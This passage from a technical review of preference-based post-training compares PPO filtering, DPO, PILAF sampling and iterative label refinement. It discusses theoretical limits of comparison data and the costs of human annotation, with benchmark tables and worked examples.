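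In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried to keep PPO away from those mistakes. They had a model write ten answers to each of 164 programming problems, then compared the reward model's scores with whether the code worked. Very high and very low scores were more reliable than middling ones. Their method therefore samples several answers to each prompt, ranks them by reward and trains on only some of them. One version picks the best answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Another picks either the best or the worst at random.

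| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.7% | 23.0% |
| Repeatedly imitating the best-scoring answers (BOND) | 80.8% | 75.2% | 30.0% |
| PPO, all sampled answers | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| PPO, best answer only | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO, best or random answer | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| PPO, best or worst answer | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

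PPO scored almost 7 points higher than DPO on LeetCode, the hardest of these programming tests, so DPO's results are a poor guide to what a separate reward model can do. But BOND, which learns by imitation, did as well as unfiltered PPO, so reinforcement learning was not essential to the gain.

The benefit of the filter itself is less certain. PPO with the best filter solved about five more of the 160 LeetCode problems than unfiltered PPO, and each score is the best of five checkpoints. Filtering also raised accuracy on one mathematics test from 82.1% to 83.8% when a program supplied the reward by checking the final answer. There were few if any wrong rewards to remove, so some of the gain probably comes from the contrast between good and bad answers.

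Choosing a filter requires true scores for a sample of answers, which are easy to get for code but hard for essays. Because the filter keeps the highest-scoring answers, it can't remove a bias that annotators share.

Another comparison of DPO and PPO gave a similar result. In the summarisation experiments of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO got worse with longer training, so the paper reports its score after training on 100,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO. A version of PPO that corrects the reward model for changes in the policy did better than both.

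However, Zhang and colleagues did not degrade their demonstrations. For LeetCode, they used model-written answers already known to be correct as SFT data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains strong reward models on a weak model's comparisons, but it studies the reward models themselves. No published test appears to combine bad demonstrations, bad comparisons and PPO. The obvious experiment is to give PPO the same flawed data as ILR, with and without filtering, and try several strengths of KL penalty. If PPO also stalled, the likely cause would be training on preferences, whereas if it kept up with ILR, the problem would lie with DPO.

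### Where better answers come from

Ranking a fixed dataset can only select from what is already in it. ILR avoids this limit by having a model write new candidates, and T-REX avoids it by learning a reward that a new policy can be trained to maximize.

*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) similarly trains a robot policy to act at a requested level of quality. Requesting the highest level can produce runs better than any demonstration, because the policy combines good segments from different runs. The method then adds the new runs to the dataset, relabels everything and retrains the policy from scratch.

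On-policy comparisons use new answers from the model, so they also show people the mistakes it makes now. These can include errors it picked up after training began, which a demonstration written earlier can't reveal. The value of the comparisons depends on which answers people see.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, developed a way to choose them. Half the time, their method samples both answers from the current model, as usual. Otherwise it samples one answer from each of two altered versions of the model, which choose the next token with probabilities

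$$\pi^{\pm} \;\propto\; \pi\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\pm\beta}.$$

The plus version amplifies what the model has learned since the starting model, and the minus version partly undoes it. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to choose either of two tokens and the current model favours the first by 4:1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the plus version favours it by 4.6:1 and the minus version by 3.5:1. These differences are small for one token but add up over a long answer.

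Feng and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the method, fitting the preferences moves the model approximately in the direction that most improves the true objective. They tested the practical version on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a reward model instead of people to choose between answers. The model being trained wrote new answers before each round of DPO in the iterative setting and at every training step in the online setting.

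| How the pairs were chosen | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Online: reward | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers from the current model | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight answers | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One answer from the current model, one from the starting model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both settings and the best balance between reward and KL divergence. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. All four methods scored much better online than in the iterative setting and stayed closer to the starting model. This is consistent with fresh comparisons being more valuable, although differences in starting point or training length may explain part of the gap.

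The theory behind PILAF conflicts with a common way of cleaning preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison depends partly on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of preferring the first answer. This product is 0.25 for two equally good answers and only 0.045 when their scores differ by 3, so close pairs can be the most informative. But annotators also make the most mistakes on close pairs, so some filters remove them.

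Both positions can be right, depending on why people disagree. An even split between two answers is useful information if it occurs because the answers are equally good, but not if it occurs because half the people misread the question. Feng and colleagues' simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry rule, so their experiments contain only the useful kind of disagreement, and the method still needs to be tested with people.

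New answers add little to a reward model's training unless they come with new judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updated a reward model during reinforcement learning using labels derived from the model's own scores, and found only a limited improvement over leaving it unchanged. Updates that also used feedback from the policy worked better.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) estimates how much fresh sampling contributes when the signal is whether an answer is correct. It compares GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples groups of answers from the current model at every step, with imitating the starting model's correct answers. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher. Repeating the imitation for three rounds, with new answers each time, narrowed the gap by 3.2 points, or about 30%. That 3.2-point gain is uncertain because running the same model on a different machine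 could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

The other 70% reflects several differences at once, including more frequent sampling, a larger learning rate and learning from wrong answers. The last difference matters for ILR, which discards whichever answer the annotator rejects. Zhang and colleagues found that PPO trained on only the best answers barely improved on SFT, which also suggests that bad answers are useful.

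A fair test would fix the total number of hours people work and vary how those hours are split among comparing PILAF's pairs, choosing replacements for ILR and ranking existing demonstrations. Each of these studies tests only part of the choice between those tasks.

### How far refinement can go

ILR's own gains slowed in the smaller GSM8K setting, where accuracy over four rounds was 36.5%, 37.4%, 38.5% and 37.9%. When Ye and colleagues varied the cap α, every sufficiently large value led to a similar share of correct labels, which suggests a ceiling.

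In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that a related kind of refinement has a permanent error. In their setup, a strong model can answer under several hidden "concepts", such as different personas. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept, but not how it answers under each one. A weak teacher supplies examples for the target task, but these contain errors. In refinement, the strong model sees these examples and writes new labels.

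The new labels use concept $k$ with probability

$$\hat q(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, k'),$$

where $q(k' \mid x)$ is how often the target uses concept $k'$, and $P(k \mid x,k')$ is the chance that the strong model infers $k$ from examples of $k'$. Suppose every answer should be in a polite persona, but the model recognises that persona from the teacher's examples only 90% of the time. Then 10% of the new labels will have the wrong persona. Relabelling more prompts in the same way doesn't help, because the same share of those labels will be wrong. The error shrinks quickly if the teacher's answers make the concept obvious.

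Training directly on the weak answers also leaves a permanent error in this model. Somerstep and colleagues show that a different procedure can avoid this error. It identifies the concepts in both models' answers, matches them, and uses the strong model's version of the right concept. They consider the procedure idealised and say it may not be practical. In a small persona experiment, training on the weak answers made the strong model less accurate. Refinement kept its accuracy but only partly transferred the persona, while the new procedure succeeded at both.

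The proof relies on strong assumptions: the strong model can already answer correctly under the right concept, the prompts come from the same distribution before and after alignment, and the answers follow known mathematical forms. It therefore offers little evidence about skills the model lacks.

It also doesn't cover ILR, because the refinement it describes has no comparison step. A comparison can add information that neither the weak labels nor the strong model contains. In the persona example, suppose the current labels and the new proposals are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. An annotator who recognises the right persona 80% of the time would raise the share of correct labels to 95.4% in one uncapped round, by the earlier formula for ILR. Further rounds with equally good, independent proposals would raise it to about 97%. An annotator who can't tell the personas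 apart would leave it at 90%.

How much ILR can improve the labels depends on whether the model ever writes a better answer and whether the annotator recognises it. Experimenters could measure both by running more rounds on problems with known answers and recording, for each label that remains wrong, whether the model ever proposed a correct answer.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which answer is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that this can keep a developer from finding a good model, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

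A model that can't tell three questions apart has to use one method for all of them. The numbers below show how useful each method's answer would be.

| Method | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The careful method has the highest total but never gives the best answer to any question. If each method gets a point for every rival it beats on each question, the quick method gets 4 points, the careful one 3 and the specialised one 2. According to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, standard RLHF is equivalent to this way of counting, so it would choose the quick method.

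No algorithm could solve this problem using only the comparisons. If the careful method scored 0.1 on every question instead of 0.9, its total would be only 0.3, but every comparison would have the same result. Comparing answers across questions would not help either, because the careful method's score lies between 0 and 1 in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues generalise this to any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from such comparisons. For a model with $m$ methods available, the best achievable model always outperforms the algorithm's choice on some objective, by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$. The result assumes many more possible questions than the model has methods or ways of telling questions apart. It also describes the worst case, so it does not predict how much a typical RLHF run loses.

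Noise in people's choices can sometimes restore the missing information. If people choose according to the standard Bradley-Terry model, they prefer the quick answer 52.5% of the time on each of the first two questions and the careful answer 71% of the time on the third. The careful method then wins 55% of comparisons overall. If the careful method were worth only 0.1 per question, it would win 37%.

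This creates a problem for cleaning the data. A developer who asked many people about each pair and kept only the majority's choice would remove the disagreement that shows how large the differences are. But Zhao and colleagues doubt that real disagreements follow the standard rule closely enough to be a reliable guide. They also prove that the problem returns under another version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its usefulness.

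They suggest that RLHF may discourage careful reasoning in this way. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, often rechecks its work unnecessarily. Rechecking is worthwhile overall if the model can't predict when a check will catch a mistake, but it makes many answers longer for no benefit. In 50 problems with two correct answers each, Gemini 2.0 Pro usually preferred the answer without backtracking. This evidence is limited because a language model judged the answers and the test left out problems where backtracking would have corrected a wrong answer.

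The proof concerns model outputs, but ILR can have the same weakness. In the example, enough correct comparisons would fill the dataset with quick answers to the first two questions and specialised answers to the third. A model that could tell the questions apart would learn to do very well, but one that couldn't would use the quick method two-thirds of the time and the specialised method otherwise, for an average total of 1.7. That is worse than using either the careful or the quick method throughout.

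The problem is smaller when answers are either right or wrong and annotators can declare a tie. It may also be smaller when people compare whole runs, as in T-REX, because a run combines many gains and losses. If people compared all three answers from each method as a set, they would see that the careful method was better.

Demonstrations would not solve this problem. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they narrow down the possible rewards less than a full set of comparisons does. A demonstration shows only that one run is at least as good as others from the same starting point, whereas people can also compare runs with different starting points.

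Zhao and colleagues' most promising remedy is to collect a few numerical scores along with the comparisons. In theory, the number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of $m$. But the scores have to reflect real usefulness, and how to collect such scores in practice is an open question. A developer could start by adding scores to a small sample and checking whether they change which model or dataset looks best.

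### What judgements and retraining cost

Working time is a rough measure of what judgements cost. At the pace Ye and colleagues asked of their workers, 1,000 comparisons take 8–17 hours, and writing 1,000 demonstrations takes twice as long.

DPO and ILR used equal numbers of comparisons in the human study, but not in the simulations:

| For 1,000 prompts in one simulated round | DPO | ILR |
|---|---|---|
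| Answers written by the model | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Comparisons | 3,000 | At most 1,000 |
| Examples used in training | 450 pairs | 2,000 demonstrations |

ILR's training figure is high because each round trains two models on half the data each and then a third on all of it. Later rounds never use the third model, so a developer could train it only once, at the end. This would cut four rounds of ILR from the equivalent of eight full SFT runs to about five.

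PPO needs the most memory. As Feng and colleagues explain, it has to load the policy, the starting model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates future reward. DPO needs only the first two, and ILR uses ordinary SFT.

PILAF saves more human work than computation. Generating a pair takes as much computation as three ordinary answers on average, compared with two for standard sampling and eight for choosing the best and worst of eight. If PILAF needs 40% fewer pairs than standard sampling, people do 40% less annotation, but generating the answers takes only 10% less computation.

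Ranking pretraining text by hand would take far longer. At the same pace, people would need about 2,100–4,200 hours to compare the 250,000 pairs that QuRating used for each quality, and probably more because the excerpts could be long.
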